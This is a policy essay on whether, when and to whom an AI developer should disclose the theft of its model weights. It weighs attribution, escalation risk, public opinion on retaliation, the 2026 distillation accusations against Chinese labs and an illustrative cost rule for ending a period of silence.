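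Even then, defenders are slower than attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic, observes that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. That is a good reason to send the early notices to software makers and laboratories, which can act quickly for many others. It is less of a reason to keep the warning from hospitals, since some of them would act in time.

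Ordinary businesses would gain little from most of this preparation if a state had stolen the model and used it only for spying. The likely targets would then be government departments, defence companies, telephone networks and other AI laboratories, which are few enough to warn privately. But private warnings would cover only part of the danger, because the developer may not know who the thief is, and some states steal money as well as secrets. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware attack.

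A spy agency that stole a model could also lose control of it. The NSA had reportedly used the EternalBlue exploit for more than five years before the Shadow Brokers published it, and the WannaCry ransomware was spreading with it within a month. The likelihood of a stolen model leaking is hard to estimate, but the harm would be limited if open-weight models had caught up by the time it happened. The public would be in much greater danger if the agency lost an unreleased model within a few months of stealing it, but software makers that already knew about the theft would have had those months to find the worst flaws.

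## Would going public deter the thief or push a government to escalate?

Most of the people who could act on a warning can get it privately. But if a government stole the model, the victim may also want that government and other countries to know it has been caught. Naming the thief publicly could discourage that government from stealing another model. It could also set off demands for retaliation that leaders on neither side wanted.

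### Rivals that keep each other's secrets

From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but the US government also kept the Soviet role secret. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that both governments were trying to stop the war from spreading. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were shooting down their airmen, many would have demanded attacks on Soviet bases, and the Soviet government would have felt obliged to hit back. As long as neither government admitted what was happening, neither had to respond in public.

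Carson thinks that a government can also signal restraint by staying silent. When it could embarrass its rival and chooses not to, it shows that it wants to limit the conflict, and the rival can reciprocate by continuing to hide what it does. This argument is separate from the one he makes with Carnegie about protecting intelligence sources, and it applies even when an announcement would expose no sources.

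Both governments could likewise stay silent about a stolen model, since a state that has stolen one has little reason to publicize it. But exposing a theft should create much less pressure for war than exposing the Soviet pilots would have, because they were killing Americans and copying a file kills nobody. The secret would also be harder to keep, because a private company and perhaps hundreds of its staff would know about the theft before the government did. If the news leaked after officials had decided to stay silent, they would face demands for a response and also have to explain why they hid the theft.

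Shuhei Kurizaki similarly argues in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that a private threat can work as well as a public one, with less risk of a fight that both sides would rather avoid. A public threat is more believable, because a leader who doesn't carry it out will look weak at home, but it also makes giving in more embarrassing for the other side. A private threat is easier to give in to, which can make up for being less believable.

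As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the victim's penalty would do 10 units of harm to the thief's government, and giving in to the victim's demand would do 3.

| | Public threat | Private threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the victim carries out the threat | 80% | 40% |
| Expected cost of refusing | 8 | 4 |
| Cost of giving in | 3, plus 4 in lost face | 3 |
| Cheaper choice for the thief's government | Give in | Give in |

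The private threat works here although it is only half as believable. If the thief's government put the chance that the threat would be carried out at 20%, its expected loss from refusing would be only 2, and it would ignore the threat.

Kurizaki's argument depends on the victim having something useful to demand. A demand to delete the weights is close to worthless, because nobody can check that a foreign intelligence service has deleted every copy. A government could more sensibly demand that the thief not publish the model, sell it or use it for attacks, or that it stop trying to steal the next one, because the victim would have some chance of noticing a violation.

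### What a public accusation adds

James Fearon made the classic argument for publicity in a 1994 article on international crises. Rivals discount private threats because a leader can bluff in private with little risk. But a leader who threatens in public and then backs down suffers politically at home, which Fearon called an audience cost. Leaders who don't intend to act will therefore avoid public threats, which gives rivals a reason to believe the ones that leaders do make.

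In a 2007 survey study, Michael Tomz tested whether leaders lose public support when they back down from a threat. He asked Americans to judge a president facing a country that had invaded its neighbour. About 16 percentage points more people disapproved when the president threatened to intervene and then didn't than when the president stayed out from the start.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined crises since 1945 and found little evidence that the public punishes leaders for backing down from threats. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they argue that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier promise, and that authoritarian governments may not understand why a democratic leader's words should bind them. They also argue that leaders avoid binding commitments and prefer vague threats that leave them a way out. In December 2014, for instance,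 when the United States blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, President Obama promised a proportionate response at a time and place of America's choosing, a promise that almost any action would have satisfied.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that the public cares about national honour whether or not a leader has made an explicit threat. In the case of a stolen model, this supports Carson's argument more than Fearon's. An announcement that names a foreign state contains no threat, so it doesn't make a later threat more believable, but it may still lead the public to expect a response.

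Governments find it hard to threaten a specific response to a cyberattack. A country can test a missile in public to show what it can do, but showing off a hacking tool prompts rivals to fix the flaw it relies on, according to War on the Rocks. Governments also need to identify the attacker quickly and confidently enough for the threat to be credible. The United States mostly uses sanctions and criminal charges, which don't require revealing a hacking tool.

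Announcing a theft without punishing the thief may be worse than either punishing the thief or keeping quiet. In July 2021 the United States and Britain blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for the attack on Microsoft's Exchange software, and the EU and NATO issued supporting statements. The United States imposed no sanctions over the attack. Two years later Chinese hackers were reading senior American officials' email. One case can't show that the weak response encouraged the next intrusion, but it gave other governments little reason to fear stealing from an American company. If the United States had kept quiet, the hackers might still have concluded that they had little to fear, but fewer other countries would have seen the attack go unpunished.

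Going public is most useful when penalties follow, and penalties often require allied support. Baram's *A sliding scale of secrecy* lists winning that support among the reasons that victims of cyberattacks go public. After Britain accused Russia in March 2018 of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal, it showed allies some of its intelligence in private, and within weeks more than 20 countries had expelled over 100 Russian officials. Most of those governments would have struggled to explain the expulsions to their voters without Britain's public accusation.

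Allies may also want reassurance. A country that hosts an American developer's data centres, or whose own companies are building models, would want Washington to tell it about a theft before the stolen model is used against it. Private briefings can provide that reassurance, unless so many allies need one that the theft won't stay secret. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, a framework for deciding when states should name the culprit, includes allies' positions among the factors to weigh, along with how well the government understands the operation and the attacker, and the wider political situation.

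The best precedent for deterring the theft of company secrets comes from 2014 and 2015. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in August 2015 the press reported that the US government was preparing sanctions. That September, during a visit to Washington, Xi Jinping agreed with Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. In 2016 FireEye reported seeing far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups.

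But the decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement, and China's reorganisation of its military hacking units at the time could explain some of it. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. Still, a public accusation, a believable penalty and a deal that let Xi concede without admitting anything may have reduced theft for a few years. A deal of that kind is close to what Kurizaki's argument supports.

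### What do people want after an attack that kills nobody?

Carson fears escalation because he assumes the public would demand a strong response. Several researchers have tested this assumption by describing cyberattacks to Americans and asking how their government should respond.

Public support for retaliation depends most on whether an attack kills people. In *Warring from the virtual to the real* (2017), Kreps and Das found that support for airstrikes was dramatically higher when a cyberattack killed Americans than when it did only economic harm. Bipartisan agreement about who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it increased support for a wider range of responses. In a 2019 experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, people were less willing to retaliate with force after cyberattacks than after other attacks that did the same damage.

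Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, showed people descriptions of attacks and varied the features at random to separate the effect of each. People generally favoured retaliation in kind, and harsher retaliation as deaths and economic damage rose. They also wanted a harsher response to state agencies and terrorist groups than to individuals or civilian hackers. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* highlights the surprising finding that people treated billions of dollars of economic damage much like several deaths.

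The developer or the government will be tempted to say what a stolen model was worth. If an official announced that a foreign state had stolen a model that cost billions to build, the public might respond more as it would to an attack with casualties than to ordinary spying. It would be odd to demand retaliation in kind, though, since the United States presumably already spies on foreign AI companies.

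Support for retaliation also depends on how certain the attribution is. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), 2,025 Americans chose between responses to attacks that varied in several ways, and they supported economic, diplomatic or military retaliation less when investigators were less sure who was responsible. But they were less willing to give the benefit of the doubt to a rival country than to an ally, so uncertainty would reduce support for retaliation less if the suspect was China or Russia, the countries most often suspected. Ryan Shandler, one of the researchers, said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that the public "won't write a blank check" for retaliation after every attack.

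Hedgecock and Sukin argue in *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) that support for retaliation depends more on an attack's covertness, meaning how certain the attribution is and when it comes, than on the attack's method or damage. Their experiment varied all of these. If they are right, confidently naming a culprit on the first day would create the most pressure to retaliate, and a tentative attribution months later would create much less.

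The closest match to a stolen model is a real event, Russia's hacking of SolarWinds' customers, which took information and killed nobody. Sukin and Hedgecock, in *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, asked Americans how their government should respond:

| Preferred response to the SolarWinds hack | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Offensive retaliation, by cyber or physical means | 42% |
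| Sanctions | 42% |
| Public denunciation of Russia | 9% |
| No response | 6% |

Their article in The National Interest adds that more than two thirds wanted offensive retaliation in a hypothetical case where Russian-sponsored agents stole large amounts of personal data in person. The comparison is imperfect because one event was real and the other imagined, but the gap is large. A thief who carried the weights out of the building on a drive might therefore provoke more anger than one who copied them over the internet, although the loss would be identical. In April 2021 the government imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled ten diplomats, a response close to the middle of public opinion.

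An older survey found even more restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an experiment in which 800 people, recruited through the online paid-task marketplace MTurk, chose a response to a crisis with a rival state. About 52% chose to calm things down, 30% a mild escalation through diplomatic or economic measures, and 18% an offensive escalation.

A thief's denial can also reduce the pressure to escalate, even if few people believe it. In the experiments in *Denying the Obvious* (2024), Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked American commercial ships and saw evidence of who was responsible. Some read that the attacker had admitted it, and others that it had denied it. The denial made people less eager to escalate, partly because it left some doubt and partly because it made them less worried about their country's reputation. The first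 experiment had 954 respondents, according to the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*. A state accused of stealing a model would almost certainly deny it, so an American president who named the thief would probably face less pressure than Washington feared in Korea. The same doubt would make it harder to rally support for sanctions.

This evidence suggests that naming a foreign state would lead the public to demand a response, most likely sanctions, and that only a minority would want an attack. But the participants in these experiments were Americans responding to invented or past events, none of which involved an AI model. If people thought the stolen model could help make a biological weapon, they might see the theft as the loss of a weapon, and SolarWinds would be a poor guide to their reaction.

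The officials who decide how to respond have more information and more reasons for caution than survey respondents do. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes the disagreement about what officials are likely to do. Optimists pointed out that no cyberattack had yet led a state to respond with armed force. Pessimists replied that the attacks kept getting worse, from power cuts in Ukraine to NotPetya, and that a state might provoke an armed response by mistake.

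### The distillation accusations of February 2026

The closest real test of naming a foreign culprit over a frontier model involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three American developers reported such attempts in February 2026. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and get around its restrictions. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

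If a public accusation forces a government to act, some penalty should have followed quickly. An obvious one was adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist of companies that American firms can't supply without a licence. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reported in June that officials from several departments had approved the listing in 2025, along with those of more than 100 other companies, but Commerce never published the decision. Sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

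Four months after the accusations, the penalty that officials had chosen beforehand was still on hold, for the reason Carson would expect. The government could still choose to do nothing despite the publicity.

Washington then tried a private warning. In July, Commerce officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote publicly that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for such conduct. This wording fits Snyder and Borghard's argument, since it lets the government put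 off a decision for years.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the advisory gave more detail than earlier American accusations. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Finance.ua's *США обвинили DeepSeek, Alibaba и еще четыре компании в копировании американских ИИ-моделей*. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The ministry made this conditional threat while both governments were preparing for talks between Trump and Xi.

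By mid-October Washington had taken no Entity List action over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). When it did act against Chinese computing power in November, it gave other reasons. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to blacklist seven companies in South-East Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the department cited the risk of chips reaching unauthorised users and that its investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba denied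 Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and that the blacklisting rule cited no specific violations by Apex.

| Date in 2026 | What Washington did | Could the February accusations explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Left DeepSeek off the Entity List | They didn't change the existing policy |
| July | Warned Chinese regulators in private, then threatened sanctions in public | Partly, though Anthropic had also accused Alibaba in June |
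| 8 September | Named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory | Probably in part, but companies had found new campaigns since February |
| 19 November | Restricted Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres | Very little, because officials had known about this gap in the chip controls long before |
| 23 November | Moved to blacklist seven companies over chips | No, the investigation of Megaspeed dates from 2024 |

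The accusations don't seem to have deterred anyone either. Since February, Anthropic has caught seven China-based laboratories running distillation campaigns against Claude, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, and OpenAI shut down the campaign it linked to Moonshot in July. The increase in accusations could come from better detection rather than more distillation, but the companies didn't stop.

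The developers' own defences may have done more. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the release was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous source is thin evidence, but if true, the account contradicts Just Security's prediction that technical defences would not deter Chinese laboratories, or at least shows that defences can slow a company without deterring it. Zhou describes one of Anthropic's new measures, which stops users from editing a conversation's history and so makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

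None of those safeguards would help against a stolen model, because the thief no longer needs the developer's service. Chip restrictions would still help, because a company running a stolen model needs chips. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power. A government could tighten chip restrictions after a theft without announcing it, though allies that host the data centres would want to know why.

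A Just Security article proposes a sequence of penalties for distillation that would also suit a theft. The government would start with the Entity List, then sanction individuals and computing services, and cut companies off from the American financial system only if these steps failed. Starting with the harshest penalty would provoke retaliation and leave the government with no stronger threat. The article expects China to retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before. Each penalty would come with conditions for lifting it. For distillation, these could include dismantling the networks of fake accounts. It is harder to find a verifiable condition for lifting penalties over stolen weights.

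Beijing would also need a different defence against an accusation of theft. It can call distillation a common practice that American companies use too, and Khaleej Times points out that distillation isn't illegal. It couldn't defend breaking into a company and copying its best model in the same way, so its legal position would be weaker. But it would probably deny the theft altogether, and the dispute would then depend on evidence that intelligence agencies might not want to publish.

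### The agencies breached in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that someone had broken into a system the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information. The article, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* by Volz, Pager and Barnes, relied on officials and others who spoke anonymously because the matter was sensitive and hadn't been made public. The intrusion reportedly happened several weeks earlier and didn't reach classified material. The intelligence director's office said only that no critical capabilities had been disrupted, and the CIA declined to comment.

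Officials named no culprit, but two unnamed people told the Times that early signs, including the use of an AI hacking tool called Artex, pointed to possible Chinese involvement, according to Outlook India's *CIA Hacked*. CNN's sources also pointed to China but couldn't say whether its government was involved, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*.

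The use of Artex is poor evidence of who was responsible, because although a Chinese engineer wrote it, anyone has been able to download it since July. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) reports that the FBI warned in an alert on 13 November that several different attackers had been using it since at least August. Artex would also suit a thief who wanted to frame China. The Times reporter stressed that the investigation was in its very early stages.

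The same thing had happened a year earlier at the Congressional Budget Office. An official email to congressional staff named no suspect, but an American official told CNN that the suspects were Chinese state-backed hackers (Lyngaas 2025, *Congressional Budget Office hacked, China suspected in breach*). The Chinese embassy replied that China opposes all cyberattacks.

A government that wants to avoid escalation can leak its suspicion instead of announcing it. A leak doesn't commit the president to a response, and Beijing can ignore it or issue a routine denial. The experiments on attribution suggest that an uncertain accusation also creates less demand for retaliation. But nobody has to stand behind a leaked claim or correct it if it is wrong, and allies can't act on it.

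Officials may not have planned any of this. Individuals leak for their own reasons, and the official silence could be due to an unfinished investigation as easily as to fear of escalation. Trump and Xi were expected to meet at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, which would have been another reason for caution about China.

Several other federal breaches came to light that month, and a Hackaday (2026) round-up found no sign of a coordinated attack. On 18 November the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, had told Congress that a series of separate technology outages weren't the work of a foreign state. No public evidence contradicts him, but IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* put his reassurance beside news of the breach six days later. If officials reassure the public about one incident while they know about another, people may trust them less when the second comes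 out, even if the reassurance was accurate. A government hiding a model theft would run this risk whenever anyone asked it about AI security.

### When a company names the state first

A private company can publicly accuse a foreign government that its own government has avoided accusing. In January 2010 Google announced that an attack originating in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Google had briefed the US government beforehand, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton asked China for an explanation the same day. China denied any involvement. Google soon stopped censoring its Chinese search results, in effect giving up most of that market, but the US government imposed no sanctions.

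A company's public accusation is enough to put pressure on the government to speak, because reporters will ask officials whether they agree. If officials agree, people will expect the government to respond. If they decline to comment, they may seem to doubt the company or to be protecting the thief. Anthropic put officials in a similar position when it blamed the Chinese state for the GTG-1002 hacking campaign.

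Past cases suggest that companies can more easily push a government to make a statement than to impose a penalty. CrowdStrike publicly blamed Russian intelligence for the breach of the Democratic National Committee on 14 June 2016. The US government didn't formally agree until 7 October, and it expelled 35 Russian diplomats at the end of December. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced years of hacking to a particular unit of the Chinese army, and American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers 15 months later. Prosecutors needed their own evidence, so the charges weren't due to Mandiant's report alone. But the government may have been glad that somebody else had made the accusation first, because a company's report lets officials discuss a foreign operation without revealing what their own agencies know.

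A developer whose best model was stolen has a worse conflict of interest than Mandiant had. It looks better if the thief was a powerful state, and it would suffer little if that state retaliated against other American industries. It also sees mainly its own network, where a skilled criminal and a state's contractor may look alike. If it names the wrong country, the government must either publicly contradict an American victim or go along with a false accusation.

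The law doesn't require a company to take that risk. Even an Item 1.05 filing needn't name the thief, and the company can share its suspicions in a confidential report to people able to check them. A developer can therefore announce the theft and leave naming the thief to the government. Reporters would still ask officials who did it, but officials could truthfully say that they were still investigating, which would be harder if the company had already named the thief.

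## How long should a theft stay undisclosed, and who should hear first?

A developer that leaves naming the thief to the government still has to decide when to announce the theft and whom to tell before then. It can use staged disclosure, which means telling successive audiences at set times, starting with the authorities and ending with the public.

### Six steps between silence and full publicity

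The table lists six options in roughly the order a developer would use them. Each option leaves the later ones available, but the developer can't take back anything it has disclosed.

| Step | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to authorities | Investigators can start early, and an intelligence agency may know who the thief is | Other possible victims can't prepare |
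| Private warnings to defenders | Rival laboratories can look for the same intruder, and software makers can fix flaws | Many more people know the secret, and anyone the developer overlooks gets no warning |
| Bare public notice | Nobody can accuse the company of a cover-up later | People worry without knowing what to do |
| Notice with technical detail | Thousands of organisations can check their own systems | Attackers learn what the developer noticed, so it has to wait for repairs |
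| Joint statement with government | The public is more likely to believe it, and sanctions or charges can follow at once | The developer loses control of the date and the wording |
| Full report later | Outside experts can check the company's account and learn from it | It takes months to write and helps people who want to sue |

Reporting a theft confidentially at first can give investigators more time. OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room on 30 September 2026 and said nothing publicly for nearly two weeks. Engadget reports that the suspected engineer allegedly left a bag elsewhere in the office on 5 October, and that security staff found a second recording device in it, along with his wallet and ID. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. If OpenAI had announced the first device immediately, he would have had a good reason to get rid of the second.

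Private warnings go to the people who can do the most with them, but any recipient could pass them on. To limit this, security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that relies on recipients' good faith. A "red" warning is for the named recipients only, while a "green" one can go to other security professionals but not to the public.

A public notice without details mainly helps the company, because hospitals and banks can't do much with it. Other people will also add details. After OpenAI announced the recording device, former employees talked to reporters about OpenAI's security. The Indian Express also reported that a member of the Saudi royal family had often been in touch with the engineer and had tried to hire him for a new AI business in Saudi Arabia.

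OpenAI and the US government stressed different things in their statements on 13 October. OpenAI gave reassurances about its weights, code and customer data. According to The Korea Times, Attorney General Todd Blanche described an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal communications and called the theft of such technology a serious threat to national security. The charge was only that the engineer had tried to intercept conversations. A company that makes a joint statement should expect officials to emphasise what matters to them, including the suspect's nationality.

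A joint American advisory on distillation in September 2026 covered campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), so no developer had to make the accusation alone. A theft would probably have only one victim, but agencies could still warn the industry about a group of thieves without naming the victim.

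A full report can wait until the investigation ends. Arnold and Llerena value public scrutiny because outside experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, asked many of the best questions about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The report should answer similar questions, such as whether earlier incidents should have warned the company, whether the harm is continuing and what investigators still don't know.

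### A rule for when to stop waiting

The hardest choice is when to move from private warnings to a public notice. The rule below is an illustration with no published source, and its numbers are guesses.

The cost of each day of silence is

*m* × *h* × *a* + *l* × *E*,

where

- *m* is the chance that someone uses the stolen model against outsiders that day;
- *h* is the harm they would do;
- *a* is the share of that harm that a public warning would avert;
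- *l* is the chance that the secret leaks that day;
- *E* is the extra cost to the company if people find out that it concealed the theft.

A day of silence also has a benefit, *g*, which is the value of that day's repairs and of intelligence about a thief who doesn't know anyone is watching. The developer should disclose on the first day when the harm from staying silent reaches *g*.

The rule applies only to the public notice. Reports to the police and warnings to other laboratories should usually go out in the first few days, because they give up little of *g*. If private warnings have already averted some of the harm, *a* should include only what a public notice would add.

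Stopping on the first such day makes sense if *g* only falls. But *g* could also jump, for example if the police expect to seize the thief's server next week or the company discovers another intrusion. Fireworks had known about its first breach for 18 days when the second occurred. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files. A company that had stayed silent until then would have had a new reason to wait a few days.

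### A criminal thief

Suppose a criminal group steals a model, and each day there is a 0.2% chance that someone uses it to attack outsiders, or about an even chance over a year. The attack would do $2 billion of harm, and a public warning would avert a quarter of it. This part of the expected cost of delaying the warning is 0.2% × $2 billion × 25%, or $1 million a day.

The daily chance of a leak is 0.5%, about what the leak rate from OpenAI's 2023 intrusion implies if 1,100 people know about the theft. If being caught would cost the company an extra $400 million, the expected cost of a leak is $2 million a day, which brings the total cost of silence to $3 million a day.

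Staying silent is worth $10 million on the first day, because staff are still closing the thief's ways in. That daily value halves every week as they finish, reaching $3 million after about 12 days, when the company should disclose the theft publicly.

This is close to what securities law might require of a listed company. If the company found the theft on Monday 1 March 2027 and decided a week later that it was material, its Item 1.05 filing would be due on Friday 12 March, 11 days after discovery. If it decided on the first day, the filing would be due on 5 March, when silence would still be worth about $6.7 million a day. Filing then instead of waiting for the rule's date would cost about $13 million, a small sum for a frontier developer.

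With these numbers, disclosing a month late is a much more expensive mistake than disclosing a week early. If the Attorney General postponed the later filing by 30 days, to 11 April, waiting until then would cost nearly $60 million more than disclosing after 12 days.

### A state that hoards the model

Now suppose a foreign intelligence service stole the model and uses it only in its own data centre. The daily chance of an attack on outsiders is 0.01%, or about 4% over a year. With the same *h* and *a*, the expected cost is only $50,000 a day. An intelligence agency in the victim's country can see where the copy runs and who uses it, so *g* stays at $5 million a day.

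Silence would be expensive only if the secret leaked. With *E* still at $400 million, the cost of silence reaches the gain when the daily leak risk nears 1.2%, which gives the secret even odds of coming out within eight weeks. At the leak rate used above, about 2,700 people would have to know for the risk to be that high, so a secret known to a few dozen officials and executives could last for years.

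The weakest assumption here is that *g* stays at $5 million. The intelligence becomes less valuable as the model ages, and the thief may move the copy somewhere the agency can't see. Suppose *g* halved every six months and only 50 people knew. Silence would then cost about $140,000 a day, and under the rule officials would disclose the theft after about two and a half years. Without an estimate of how quickly the intelligence is losing value, they could keep finding reasons to wait, as officials did with Venona.

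### How far the answers move

The table changes one guess at a time in the criminal example.

| Change | Daily cost of silence | Disclose after |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3m | 12 days |
| Daily chance of an attack is 1%, not 0.2% | $7m | 4 days |
| Harm is $20 billion, not $2 billion | $12m | At once |
| A warning averts nothing | $2m | 16 days |
| Daily chance of a leak is 0.1%, not 0.5% | $1.4m | 20 days |
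| Daily chance of a leak is 2% | $9m | 1 day |
| Being caught costs an extra $4 billion, not $400 million | $21m | At once |
| The gain halves every two weeks, not every week | $3m | 24 days |

Most of these answers fall within three weeks. The cost of being caught is probably the most important guess, because it could plausibly be many times larger than the $400 million assumed here, which is 0.04% of Anthropic's $1.1 trillion value. If concealment cost such a company an extra 1% of its value, or $11 billion, the risk of a leak alone would cost $55 million a day in the criminal example. In the state example, silence would be worthwhile only while fewer than about 100 people knew. But studies of share prices can't separate the penalty for hiding an attack from the rest of the loss.

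The size of the harm matters most if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In the state example with 50 people in on the secret, the expected harm would outweigh the value of the intelligence once *h* reached about $200 billion, and a pandemic could cost trillions. That threshold assumes a public notice would avert a quarter of the harm, but it would probably avert less, especially if DNA synthesis companies had already received a private notice. If it averted only 2.5%, the threshold would rise to about $2 trillion.

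Private warnings reduce the harm that a public notice can avert, which favors waiting, but they also raise the chance of a leak, which favors going public sooner. Suppose that warning software makers leaves only 10% of the harm in the criminal example for a public notice to avert and raises the daily chance of a leak to 0.8%. Silence would then cost $3.6 million a day, and the company should go public after 10 days instead of 12. The warnings would still be worth sending because they protect people sooner, but each one makes it more urgent to finish the repairs.

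### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up losses that fall on different people. An attack harms hospitals, banks and their customers, while a leak of the secret harms the company. A company that ignored the harm to outsiders would count only $2 million a day in the criminal example and wait 16 days instead of 12. The company supplies most of the guesses, and it has reasons to overstate the value of its repairs and understate the chance of an attack. A government agency could make its own estimates, but it might overvalue the intelligence it gathers.

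People may also have a claim to know about the theft that doesn't depend on whether they can protect themselves. The rule gives the public's interest no weight if a warning would avert nothing. But voters are deciding how strictly to regulate these companies, and legislators are writing laws about model security, and they might decide differently if they knew that someone had stolen a frontier model. A delay of a few weeks does little damage to that claim, but a delay of several years could keep the theft hidden through an election or the passage of a major law.

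The announcement itself also hurts the company, for example by lowering its share price. If the theft will become public anyway, waiting only postpones that harm. If the theft might stay secret forever, avoiding the harm gives the company another reason to conceal it, but shouldn't count as a benefit to society.

### When the company and the government want different dates

In the state example, the victim's government gets most of the benefit of silence, and the company takes most of the risk. If the daily chance of a leak were 0.5%, silence would cost the company $2 million a day while the intelligence agency gained $5 million. Under the rule, the theft should stay undisclosed because the total is positive, but the company would want to disclose it.

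The US government has only limited ways to stop a company from disclosing a theft. It can postpone an Item 1.05 filing or classify what it tells the company. Most state breach laws let police ask a company to delay notifying customers during an investigation. But the government would struggle to stop a private company from announcing what it found in its own logs. In practice, it would have to persuade the company, which may depend on the government for contracts and for help against the thief.

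Officials could make that easier by putting the request in writing. When F5 disclosed its breach in 2025, it could say that the Justice Department had determined that a delay was warranted. A written request makes a company look much less as if it had been hiding something, which lowers *E* in the rule. But it can also make the company less eager to ask whether the delay is still necessary.

A government may instead want to announce a theft to justify sanctions or warn allies, while the company wants to finish a share sale first. The government can publish its own findings, and the company can do little except argue that the announcement would expose unrepaired systems.

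Either dispute would be easier to settle with a default date agreed beforehand. Software security has a precedent. Project Zero, a Google team that finds flaws in other companies' products, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then generally publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. The maker knows the deadline from the start and can't get more time by stalling.

A developer and an agency might agree to tell the public about a stolen model after 14 days unless one of them gives a specific reason to wait. Each extension could last 30 days, and any after the second might need approval from an official outside the service collecting the intelligence. The main benefit is that somebody has to defend each delay. One drawback is that a thief who knew about the agreement could take a long silence to mean that nobody had noticed the theft, though this would be unreliable because the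 silence could also be due to extensions.

### Agreements made before a theft

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to frontier AI. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) lists the six companies taking part as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers possible culprits, attack methods and technical indicators, so a developer whose weights were stolen could use it to warn the others about the intruder.

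It also lets recipients use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring, so a rival couldn't use news of a theft to win customers. But telling an authority isn't on the list, so it's unclear whether recipients could pass the news on to a government. Five competitors could therefore know about a theft that no government had heard of.

The first year of sharing seems to have dealt mostly with problems other than theft. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum planned to test sharing with frontier developers that aren't members, and to build channels to governments where needed. As of its May 2026 brief, it was still exploring how to share with governments.

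The brief warns against reporting deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause and full effects of an incident, because such deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports. The Forum's members would benefit from longer deadlines because they would have to write the reports, but the corrections that followed the Hugging Face and Fireworks announcements support their point. The warning applies less to the two-part report that Arnold and Llerena propose, because a developer can tell an agency in one sentence that someone has copied its weights, even if it doesn't yet know how.

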